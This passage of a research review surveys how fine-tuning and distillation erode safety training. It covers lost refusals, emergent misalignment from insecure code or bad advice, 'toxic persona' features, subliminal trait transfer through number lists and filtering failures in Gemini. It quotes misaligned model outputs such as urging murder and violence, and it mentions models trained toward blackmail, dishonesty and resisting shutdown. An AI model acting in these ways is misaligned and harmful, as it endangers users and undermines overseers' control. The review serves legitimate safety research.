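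Cao and colleagues looked for signs of this inside their models. They trained probes to tell harmful from harmless requests by the original model's internal activity, then applied the same probes to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that carried out 91.7% of harmful requests. But slightly later, at the last token before the answer begins, the versions that had lost refusals kept a median of only 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87% in the others. Less separation remained in models whose compliance had risen more.

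The models therefore still represented which requests were harmful. Probes show only what information the activity contains, so they do not prove that the fading signal caused the loss of refusals. However, the close match between the two makes a connection plausible.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) gives evidence that the harmful content was already in the model. The researchers deleted selected parameters (pruning) to remove the mechanism behind harmful answers, then fine-tuned the models on Dolly. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.30 after fine-tuning without pruning and 0.04 with it. If Dolly had taught the model harmful content, the pruned version should have learned it too. Pruning reduced harmfulness less in the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, from 0.22 to 0.15.

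Two other papers help explain why the suppression is fragile. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing a particular 3% of a model's parameters destroyed its safety behaviour, while changing a random 3% had almost no effect. It also cites a sharp drop in refusals within five training steps. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* concludes that fine-tuning moves safety behaviour to less influential parts of the model instead of erasing it, and proposes a way to restore it.

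Dolly thus increases the model's toxicity without supplying the toxic content, which makes this a case of trait transfer. Fine-tuning on narrow data can also change a model's character as a whole, but weaker control over existing patterns is enough to explain the Dolly result. A filter would remove almost nothing from Dolly. Filtering the pretraining corpus could still help, because the model would then have fewer toxic patterns for later training to bring out.

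### Compliance and toxicity in newer models

A model that refuses fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning does not always produce more toxic language. Fraser and colleagues used Perspective to score the toxicity of replies in which two models complied with requests for hate speech. After fine-tuning on Dolly, Mistral-7B's replies became more toxic, averaging about 0.3, with some scoring far higher. Llama-3.2-1B's replies hardly changed in toxicity, although the model complied with more harmful requests. Some of its replies technically did what the user asked but were essentially harmless.

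Fraser and colleagues also found that random variation can be large. They repeated each fine-tuning run five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine such things as the order of the examples. After four passes through Dolly, the share of harmful requests that Llama carried out ranged from 73% to 82%. Compliance rose substantially in every run, so chance does not explain the overall effect, but it could explain small differences between single runs.

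Training models to reason step by step can also raise toxicity. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* compares three Qwen2.5 chat models with versions fine-tuned on worked solutions. On toxic prompts, the average Perspective score, out of 100, changed as follows:

| Model size | Chat model | After training on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 11.9 | 40.4 |
| 7 billion | 32.6 | 41.2 |
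| 14 billion | 27.4 | 44.3 |

Average toxicity rose from 24.0 to 41.9. The paper gives a starting average of 17.7, but that includes two chat models that had no version of this kind. As with Dolly, the models started far apart and ended close together. Telling them not to write anything toxic lowered the average only to 40.9.

Part of the increase in toxicity may come from a general malfunction. The fine-tuned models also declined to answer 83% of short, simple moral questions and got almost no questions about the news right. A model like this might score as toxic just because it repeats the hostile prompt. The study also reports lower toxicity in two models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model. But DeepSeek did not start from the chat models used for comparison, so those results do not show whether safety training survives fine-tuning.

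### Gentler training and added safety examples

Some of the damage comes from how people fine-tune. Qi and colleagues noticed that refusals weakened more with a higher learning rate, which makes each training step larger, and with smaller batches, which average over fewer examples per step. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that poor settings are often the main problem. Adjusting the settings cut unsafe replies after training on Dolly from 16.0% to 4.6% and left the model about as useful.

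They reduced the rate to about 3% by keeping a running average of the parameters during training:

average(t) = η × average(t−1) + (1 − η) × parameters(t).

With η = 0.9, a parameter that jumps from 1.0 to 2.0 in one step moves the average only to 1.1. The averaged model therefore changes slowly and stays closer to the safety-trained original. Kim and colleagues also found that 15,000 examples from another instruction dataset, ORCA, caused no unsafe replies, even with ordinary training.

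These results come from small models, and the test counted a reply as safe if it contained a typical refusal phrase, but they still show that the loss of safety from fine-tuning is not fixed. Cao and colleagues used one set of training settings for LoRA and another for full fine-tuning, so gentler settings might have spared some of their models. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives theoretical limits on how much safety a model can keep as it gains new abilities. Both findings can be true if common settings reduce safety more than these limits require.

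The type of training may also matter. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* reports that models kept their safety guardrails when trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems.

A more direct remedy is to mix examples of refusals into the new data. The survey *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024) describes this as a way to improve safety considerably without making models less useful. But Qi and colleagues found only a partial improvement. When they added 250 safety examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. The rate was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, compared with 5.5% before fine-tuning.

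Such mixtures usually aim for good safety on average. A model can become slightly safer on 95 prompts and much less safe on five, and the average may still look fine. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) describes a method that instead limits how often safety gets worse during fine-tuning, and reports fewer such declines than with standard mixtures. To prevent toxicity, the limit would have to cover hostile prompts.

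## Narrow fine-tuning on text without abuse that changes the whole model

Fine-tuning on a general instruction set such as Dolly can weaken the effects of safety training, so the model is less able to suppress toxic patterns it had already learned. Some much narrower datasets seem to change the model's character instead. After fine-tuning on a single task, the model gives hostile or strange answers about subjects that do not appear in the fine-tuning data.

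### Insecure code and hostile answers

Betley, Tan and colleagues described this effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and *Nature* published their results in January 2026. "Misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what developers intend, such as harming users, and "emergent" means it appears outside the subject of the training data. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained security flaws and did not warn the user about them.

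The fine-tuned model misbehaved in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity. Betley and colleagues got a similar effect from lists of "evil numbers", which are numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666.

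The control experiments show that flawed code alone was not enough to produce the effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not arise with secure code, or with insecure code requested for an educational purpose, such as teaching examples. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model specialised in programming.

The questions were open-ended, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. The best-known result comes from eight of them, on which GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time. But Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues chose these eight afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. These rates are per answer, unlike the toxicity probabilities in the filtering experiments. If every question had a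 6% chance of getting a misaligned answer, the chance of at least one in 25 attempts would be 79%.

Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment with four large models in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. They asked each version the eight questions 30 times, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better behaviour.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
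|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on secure code did not lower the OpenAI models' scores, but it lowered the Qwen models' scores by 5 and 11 points, so part of the Qwen models' decline with insecure code came from fine-tuning on code of any kind. Insecure code lowered the scores of all four models by at least 21 points more than secure code did.

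Misaligned answers are not necessarily toxic, since bad medical advice can be polite, but some are plainly threatening. Schreiber and Goldstein had two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 complete a sentence about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The version trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the one trained on insecure code wrote "track them down and confront them with a gun" and then described a killing.

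A toxicity filter would pass the training data, because Python code contains no insults or threats, but the code is still harmful because it leaves anyone who runs it open to attack. A scanner for security flaws could find many of the examples, but it would also flag the insecure code written for teaching, which did no damage to the model when used for fine-tuning. Telling the two apart requires reading each request together with its answer, as with the Reddit replies that were offensive only after a particular comment.

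The effect also differs from the loss of refusals that follows fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that an emergently misaligned model can still refuse direct requests for harm. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse. After fine-tuning on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so losing safety training can't be the whole explanation.

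### Bad advice, old bird names and biographical facts

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with subjects other than code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, along with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. Fine-tuning on wrong answers from any of the fields made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and fine-tuning on correct ones did not. When a user needed money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

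Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, which were often comically absurd. This is a problem for anyone who checks data by reading it, because subtle errors are harder to notice.

An expert could find the fault in bad advice or insecure code, but some training text is harder to audit because no single example has a fault. Betley, Cocola and colleagues reported two such cases in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025). In one, they fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it were the 19th century, even in conversations unrelated to birds. For example, it named the electric telegraph as a major recent invention.

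In the other case, the researchers wrote 90 facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner's music. Each fact was harmless and not enough by itself to identify him. A reader would not object to a question about favourite composers with the answer "Wagner", and a toxicity classifier should not flag it. However, a model fine-tuned on these facts took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned.

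Fine-tuning on the bird names made the model respond as if it were in the 19th century, which is not in itself toxic. A 19th-century character might express that century's opinions about women or other races, but someone would have to measure how often. The biographical facts are more relevant to this report because they evoke a hateful persona.

Other researchers have fine-tuned models on unpopular tastes in art and music, or on answers about excrement. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments with Llama-3.1-8B and found that 5.88% and 4.52% of coherent answers were misaligned. They suggest that any unusual dataset may cause some misalignment just by pushing a model away from its normal behaviour. If so, a study of insecure code or bad advice should subtract this background rate before attributing the rest to a particular cause.

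### How a change of character could spread

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning selects a character, or persona, that the model already knows how to imitate. The argument runs as follows:

1. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text by many kinds of people, including villains and internet trolls. To do this well, it has to work out what sort of person is writing.
2. Later training makes one character, a helpful assistant, the default.
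3. Fine-tuning rewards the model for predicting the new answers. If a malicious or careless character would be more likely to write them, shifting towards that character lowers the loss.
4. The character brings its other habits along, so the model also changes on subjects that the new data do not cover.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how small hints can add up. Consider a model that is undecided between a helpful and a malicious character, and begins with odds of only 1 to 999 in favour of the malicious one. After n training examples, the odds are

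odds(n) = odds(0) × ∏ p(answer i | request i, malicious) / p(answer i | request i, helpful).

If the malicious character is twice as likely as the helpful one to write each insecure answer, ten such answers multiply the odds that the character is malicious by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which makes them about even. If the user has asked for flawed code to show to a class, a helpful assistant would write it too, so the ratio is close to 1 and the odds hardly change. This matches the control experiment, in which fine-tuning on insecure code requested for teaching did no harm.

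The same arithmetic applies to the biographical facts. A fact that fits one person in ten reveals almost nothing about who is being described, but nine such independent facts together fit only one person in a billion. A filter that scores each example separately cannot detect this, because only the combination identifies the person.

The formula is only an analogy, because training adjusts parameters in small steps and does not calculate such odds. Domingues and colleagues say the cause of emergent misalignment is still contested. Some researchers attribute it to features of the training process rather than to characters, and the rival theories are hard to compare because their supporters used different models and datasets.

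### The toxic persona inside GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters in GPT-4o's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers trained the autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, on the assumption that the important features would form at that stage. They then proceeded in three steps:

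1. They recorded the activity on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and ranked the 2.1 million features by how much they had increased.
2. They took 1,000 of the features that had increased and used steering to strengthen each in turn in the original GPT-4o. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.
3. They weakened the same ten features in the misaligned models to see whether behaviour improved.

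The feature with the strongest effect was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary web text, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o, which had not been fine-tuned on anything harmful, answer like a comically evil character. Weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its average activity also separated every misaligned model in the main experiments from every aligned one.

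The researchers changed the feature and observed the effect, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. But the toxic persona is only part of the mechanism. Strengthening it increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, and several of the other features related to sarcasm. Models trained on insecure code tended to talk about control or invading people's privacy, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful recommendations.

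The reasoning that some models write before answering provides another kind of evidence. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers. In its reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona" or used names such as AntiGPT.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, from which the dataset's creators had removed openly harmful answers. Between 17% and 35% of answers to the eight standard questions were misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after fine-tuning on good advice.

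Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B, the largest of these models, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, more than any of the fine-tuning had. To test whether any strong disturbance would do the same, the researchers also strengthened randomly chosen features in the other three models. On average, this produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time.

### Where the characters come from

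If fine-tuning only selects a character, the character must come from earlier training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports this with evidence from Ai2's Olmo 3 7B. Directions for several character traits appeared early in pretraining, and applying them to the finished chat model still changed its behaviour.

The abuse may originate in toxic pretraining text even when the fine-tuning data contain none. GPT-4o was trained on a great deal of human writing before it was fine-tuned on insecure code. Emergent misalignment shows that filtering the fine-tuning data for toxicity is not enough, but it doesn't show how the same fine-tuning would affect a model never trained on toxic text.

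Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents to find out what kind of text the features respond to. The highest-ranked documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, sarcastic opinion pieces and political blogs. A toxicity filter would remove some of these but leave many, since a fan page about a villain is usually not abusive. Removing such pages from a corpus before pretraining would be a direct test, but Vetter and colleagues lacked the computing power.

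Costa and Vicente propose that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to tell characters apart. They had models play 100 people and answer a questionnaire about moral values on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose the extremes, 0 or 5, in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after insecure code. The same character's answers also varied more from one attempt to the next. Since secure code caused part of the change, some of this damage is an ordinary effect of fine-tuning.

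### Reversing the change

A small amount of good data undid most of the misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o version trained on 6,000 insecure answers and trained it further on secure code. After about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Even correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, lowered the rate to 0.5%.

This quick recovery fits the persona account, because a little retraining should be enough to bring back an assistant character that the model can still produce. On a broader set of tests, however, some kinds of misbehaviour stayed above their original level. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

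Schreiber and Goldstein found that developers can often avoid emergent misalignment by stopping fine-tuning earlier. They saved copies of each model during fine-tuning and looked for the last one that was no more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. In five of the seven training runs that led to misalignment, this copy had already learned at least 90% of the task. They conclude that emergent misalignment mostly comes from training for too long.

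### Screening data by the direction in which they push a model

If harmful shifts follow recognisable directions, a developer can measure how far a dataset would push a model along them before training on it. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed this in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction for one character trait, such as malice or flattery. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. The researchers record the model's internal activity while it gives replies with and without the trait, and subtract one average from the other:

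v = average activity (replies with the trait) − average activity (replies without it).

To screen a dataset, researchers compare the model's activity on each training reply with its activity on the reply it would have given itself, and measure the difference along v, the direction for the trait being tested. With invented numbers, if a training reply measured 3.0 for malice and the model's own reply measured 1.0, training on that reply would push the model two units towards malice, even if the text looked innocent.

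Chen and colleagues found that this measure predicted which datasets would shift a model's character. It also flagged individual examples that a language-model judge had passed as harmless but that shifted the model's character in training. The judge checks the text for the trait, while the persona vector measures how the model represents the text. The method works only for traits that someone has defined, so a screen for malice might not detect that training on bird names will make a model respond as if it were in the 19th century.

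The toxic persona feature can also give an early warning of misalignment. Wang and colleagues built training sets of 6,000 examples with different proportions of good and bad ones. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was bad, or 75% of the code. But the feature's activity had already risen clearly when 5% of the examples were bad and the usual test still found no misalignment.

People are poor at predicting such effects by reading the data. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, showed machine-learning researchers 64 datasets, some with more surprising effects than others, and asked which behaviour each would cause. They chose correctly in 63% of trials, when guessing would have given 50%. A leading language model reached 86%, which suggests that models could help to screen training data for effects that human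 reviewers would miss.

*Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, published by Anthropic in November 2026) found that harmful examples with little effect on their own can have a harmful effect once a developer adds clean, contrasting ones. The effect appears when a prompt shares a feature that sets the harmful examples apart from the clean ones.

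### Machine-written examples and real data

Researchers made most of the datasets in this research by instructing a language model to write thousands of bad answers of the same kind, which a developer would be unlikely to collect by accident. Human-written data have had much weaker effects. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 insecure functions from real software projects. When they excluded versions of the model that had become incoherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned.

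Vetter and colleagues compared human and machine writing more directly. They took 1,000 of the web documents that most activated Gemma 3's harmful-persona feature and turned them into answers to invented questions. In one version, a language model only cleaned up the human text. In another, it wrote a new question and answer inspired by each document. The table shows the results at the same learning rate, including a control based on random documents.

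| Training answers | Misaligned | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, about villains and domination | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Machine-written, inspired by the same documents | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| Machine-written, inspired by random documents | 4.0% | not given |

The subject matter contributed to the effect, since random documents led to less misalignment. But the human-written text mostly made the model incoherent. This may be because a web page does not resemble an assistant's reply, so training on it does not link the villain to the assistant's role.

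*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) supports this explanation with an experiment that involved no fine-tuning. The researchers put harmful answers about finance or sports into a model's prompt. When these answers appeared as examples of how to reply, a judge rated 27.5% of the model's later answers as misaligned for finance and 26.3% for sports. The judge rated none as misaligned when the same harmful answers appeared as part of a document.

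Another possible cause is that machine-written answers carry traces of the model that wrote them, since a teacher model can pass on traits through its outputs. This cannot be the only cause, because in the reinforcement learning experiment o3-mini wrote its own answers, received only a score for each, and still became misaligned.

Side effects have also occurred in real products. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset of business skills that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest when Anthropic trained the model on it. They also produced 6,575 artificial datasets that caused behaviours such as recommending self-harm or resisting shutdown. Automatic judges rated many of these datasets as natural as real training data. However, a dataset was included if it raised the behaviour above its normal rate and produced it in as few as three test answers. The collection therefore shows that many ordinary-looking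 datasets can have side effects, but not that the effects are usually large.

### How common the effect is, and how much of it is abuse

Models differ widely in how they react to the same data. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two runs for most of the analysis. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both runs. They are among the largest open models, with more than 200 billion parameters each. Smaller models can also become misaligned, as Vetter and colleagues showed with harmful advice. Insecure code may be a weaker hint about character than bad medical advice.

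Domingues and colleagues measured abuse separately from other misbehaviour. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, including insecure code, wrong financial advice and flattering answers, and tested them on 3,202 prompts. For each of eight behaviours, they calculated

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

which is the increase as a share of the largest increase possible. A model whose abusive replies rose from 10% to 28% would score 0.18 / 0.90 = 0.20. The table gives averages over the datasets.

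| Model | Abusive and toxic content | Deception | All eight behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.644 | 0.641 | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.311 | 0.446 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.191 | 0.334 | 0.197 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.178 | 0.408 | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.173 | 0.587 | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.162 | 0.583 | 0.217 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.046 | 0.425 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

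Abuse rose in seven of the eight models, though in most of them it rose much less than deception did. Versions trained on good answers to the same questions hardly changed, so the wrong answers caused the increase. These are averages over very different datasets, and the prompts were designed to bring out each behaviour, so the figures do not show how often training on insecure code alone would lead a model to insult someone in an ordinary conversation. Ministral lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, and some of its high scores may reflect that damage.

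The two newest models changed least, possibly because they were trained better. But Domingues and colleagues suggest a technical reason for Qwen3.8's result. They used LoRA, which in this model left the mechanism that combines information across tokens untouched in 48 of 64 layers.

The choice of questions can hide an effect entirely. Averaged over the eight models, insecure code produced a rate of 0.00 on the eight standard questions but raised the discrimination score by 0.18. Across all the datasets, the standard questions were a fair guide to how much a model had changed overall, but a poor guide to which behaviours had changed.

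Scoring also affects the measured rate of misalignment. Gupta and colleagues rescored one set of answers with different judges and slightly different rules for borderline cases, and the share rated misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A difference of a few points between two studies may therefore come entirely from the scoring. The judges agree fairly well with people. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, human raters checked 320 answers and found that the judge had caught 85% of the misaligned ones and wrongly flagged about 1% of the rest.

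## Filtered text written by another model

Developers often fine-tune one language model on text written by another, which is called distillation. A teacher model answers thousands of prompts, a filter removes the unsuitable answers, and a student model trains on the rest. The student can still pick up traits of the teacher that none of the remaining answers show.

### Number lists from a teacher with a trait

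In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described how a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when that output is unrelated to the trait. They named this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their study in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through semantically unrelated data*. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then discarded every reply that contained anything besides numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. According to ITC.ua's *Kill it in your sleep*, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal in 12% of answers before this training and in more than 60% afterwards. Numbers from a teacher that had not been told it loved owls had no such effect.

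The researchers then tested a harmful trait by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it misaligned, as in the emergent misalignment experiments. This teacher wrote number lists. Since lists of "evil numbers" alone can misalign a model, the filter also removed numbers such as 666 and 911. In another version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning for school math problems. The researchers kept only correct solutions and had a language model discard any reasoning that seemed misaligned. For comparison, they used teachers that had stayed aligned after fine-tuning on secure code or on insecure code requested for educational purposes.

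Students of the misaligned teacher gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of the aligned teachers. In one exchange, which appears in Futurism's *Devil in the Details*, a user said they had had enough of their husband, and the student recommended killing him in his sleep and getting rid of the evidence.

The effect also occurred with computer code, and IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* reports that it persisted even with examples the researchers had read and judged neutral. The number lists are the clearest example of trait transfer because even a perfect toxicity classifier would have found nothing in them to remove. As with insecure code, though, the violent content must have come from pretraining, since a model can't learn what murder is from number lists.

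### Why the starting point matters

Subliminal learning mostly fails between unrelated models. Data from an OpenAI model did not influence Alibaba's Qwen, or vice versa, according to Vice's *AI is talking behind our backs about glue-eating and killing us all*. Traits did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which Cloud and colleagues attribute to shared initial parameters. If the numbers contained a code that any model could learn to read, the choice of student model should matter much less.

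Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain the pattern. It applies to a teacher and a student that begin with the same parameters, and the argument has four steps:

1. The teacher takes one small training step towards its trait. This moves its parameters by Δ_T.
2. On any input, the teacher's output changes by approximately J Δ_T. The matrix J records how much each output changes as each parameter increases. It is the same for both models, because they started from the same point.
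3. The student now takes one step towards matching the teacher's new output on that input. With a learning rate of α, its parameters move by Δ_S = α Jᵀ J Δ_T.
4. The product of the two movements is Δ_T · Δ_S = α ‖J Δ_T‖². A square is never negative, so the student's step cannot point away from the teacher's.

The teacher's step reduced its loss on the trait, so a small enough step by the student in a compatible direction will also reduce that loss or, at worst, leave it about the same. The input can be unrelated to the trait. In a small image experiment, a student learned to classify handwritten digits by matching its teacher's outputs on random noise, as long as both started from the same parameters.

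Suppose the models have two parameters and the teacher's step is (0.3, 0.4). On some irrelevant input, J is (1, 2), so the teacher's output rises by 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1. With α = 0.1, the student moves by 0.1 × 1.1 × (1, 2) = (0.11, 0.22). Both parameters move in the same direction as the teacher's, and the dot product with the teacher's step is 0.121. A student with a different starting point, where J is (1, −2), moves by (0.11, −0.22) for the same gap of 1.1. The dot product is then −0.055, so this student matches the output better but moves away from the trait.

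*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only the student's first step, while real distillation takes many. When the teacher has moved further from the starting point, its more distinctive outputs give the student a clearer signal, but the student may recover a smaller fraction of the change. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) adds that the student learns about the teacher only through its outputs. If these have far fewer dimensions than the internal activity behind them, most of the teacher's change doesn't show up in the outputs, so the student can't learn it.

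Language models also depart from the theorem's assumptions. The student is trained on filtered tokens sampled from the teacher's probabilities, not on the probabilities themselves. The theorem makes transfer plausible in this setting but does not prove it.

### Learning the teacher's steering vector

In June 2026, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues offered a more detailed explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They argue that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts on a model much as steering does, by adding a roughly constant vector to the teacher's internal activity. A student trained on the teacher's output learns to behave as if the same vector had been added to its own activity.

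They calculated the teacher's vector by averaging its activity with the instruction and subtracting the average with a neutral one. For the student, they subtracted the average before fine-tuning from the average after it. Most of their tests used number lists and Qwen2.5-7B, and the results fit the explanation:

- As training went on, the student's vector pointed more and more in the teacher's direction. With numbers from a neutral teacher, the similarity stayed at about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction.
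- When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher's activity while it wrote, almost none of the preference reached the student, although the teacher still had its instruction.
- When they gave the teacher the vector but no instruction, the preference passed to the student.
- Undoing the student's shift along its own vector removed more than half of the preference it had acquired.

According to this account, the vector makes the model talk about cats and also slightly changes which numbers it chooses, in ways that mean nothing to a reader. The filter removes the talk of cats but leaves the numbers. Because the vector helps the student predict those numbers, training installs the vector in the student, which then talks about cats too.

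A trait has odd effects on the numbers a model writes, and these effects differ from model to model, which would explain why a student from another family does not inherit the trait. When Blank and colleagues steered Olmo 3 7B with its own vector for a trait, Olmo became worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written with the same trait.

An earlier theory held that certain numbers and animal names are linked inside the model, so that making a number more likely also makes the linked animal more likely. Blank and colleagues object that a simple link between words would lead a student model that has learned to prefer cats to name the cat as its least favourite animal too, which it never does. Other researchers had found that the preference still passed to the student when they excluded the linked numbers from training.

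The vector account predicts which traits will pass. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals on Qwen. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector never made the original model name the animal, and neither did training on the numbers. They did not test hostility, but in the OpenAI experiments, strengthening a single "toxic persona" feature was enough to make GPT-4o misaligned, so one vector may be able to carry a hostile character.

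The effect also depended on the training method and the model. It appeared with LoRA, but when the researchers trained all the parameters, it appeared in none of three models. It disappeared with plain gradient descent, even though the student learned to predict the numbers about as well. Unlike Adam, the usual alternative, plain gradient descent doesn't scale the updates for each parameter separately, so a few parameters with very large gradients obscure the weak signal from the vector. Gemma 3 4B acquired preferences much less readily than Qwen did.

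### Random numbers with no teacher

In November 2026, Long and Paulo got a similar effect without a teacher model in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*. They took 19,990 prompts asking for more numbers and filled in the replies with a random number generator, so the data could not contain traces of another model's preferences. Then they chose which of the numbers Llama-3.2-1B would learn to predict.

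To choose which numbers to mask (leave out of the loss), they first trained the model on all the random numbers. They then estimated how far training on each number would push the model towards naming a particular animal as its favourite, and called this the number's influence score. Finally, they trained a fresh copy of the model with the lowest-scoring 27% of numbers masked. The table gives the share of answers that named the animal, averaged over five training runs for the trained models.

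| Animal | Untrained model | After masking the numbers that counted against it |
|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 17% | 80% |
| Cat | 2% | 54% |
| Lion | 13% | 47% |
| Wolf | 4% | 45% |

Masking the numbers that most favoured an animal lowered its rate to about zero. Masking numbers at random left the elephant's rate at 18% to 21%, close to where it began. The rate changed little for some animals and hardly at all for the polar bear.

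The effect was spread across many numbers. Masking only the tenth that counted most against the elephant raised its rate to 50%, and masking each later tenth in the ranking had a steadily smaller effect. The best numbers to mask differed between models, and even between training runs of the same model with different random seeds. The method worked best on models that treat a multi-digit number as one token. Long and Paulo present the work as preliminary and are unsure why the method works.

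The selection procedure had an explicit target, and there is no reason to expect a toxicity filter to remove exactly the tokens that keep a model from becoming hostile. The experiment still shows that a model's behaviour can depend on which harmless tokens it trains on, even when every token is random. Inspecting the data for a message from a teacher would have found nothing, because no teacher was involved.

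### Traits that survived filtering in Gemini

Animal preferences are convenient to measure, but developers care more about unwanted habits in the models they release. Google DeepMind had found that most safety-relevant traits of its Gemini models seemed to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning on sample answers, rather than from later reinforcement learning. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026), Josh Engels and Neel Nanda examined why the obvious remedy, removing the sample answers that display a trait, so often fails.

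They studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash:

- **Negative emotion:** how much distress the model expresses, on a scale from 0 to 10, when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong.
- **Date confusion:** how often it doubts that the year is really 2026 when summarising documents from that year.
- **Blackmail:** how often it resorts to blackmail in a contrived office scenario.

As with toxicity, developers would like to remove these traits by deleting training examples. The traits are not toxic in the narrow sense, because a model can doubt the date, express despair or attempt blackmail without using offensive language.

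Engels and Nanda considered seven explanations for why deletion fails:

| Explanation | Why the trait would survive filtering |
|---|---|
| Mild examples | Some answers show the trait too faintly for the filter to detect, and the model generalises from them to stronger forms. |
| Subliminal learning | The answers carry traces of the teacher that have nothing to do with the trait's content. |
| A persona from pretraining | The data lead the model to see itself as Gemini, and it adopts what it read about Gemini during pretraining. |
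| A persona inferred from the answers | The remaining answers still fit an assistant that has the trait. |
| Gaps in the prompts | The data do not show how to behave in the tested situation, so the model falls back on habits from pretraining. |
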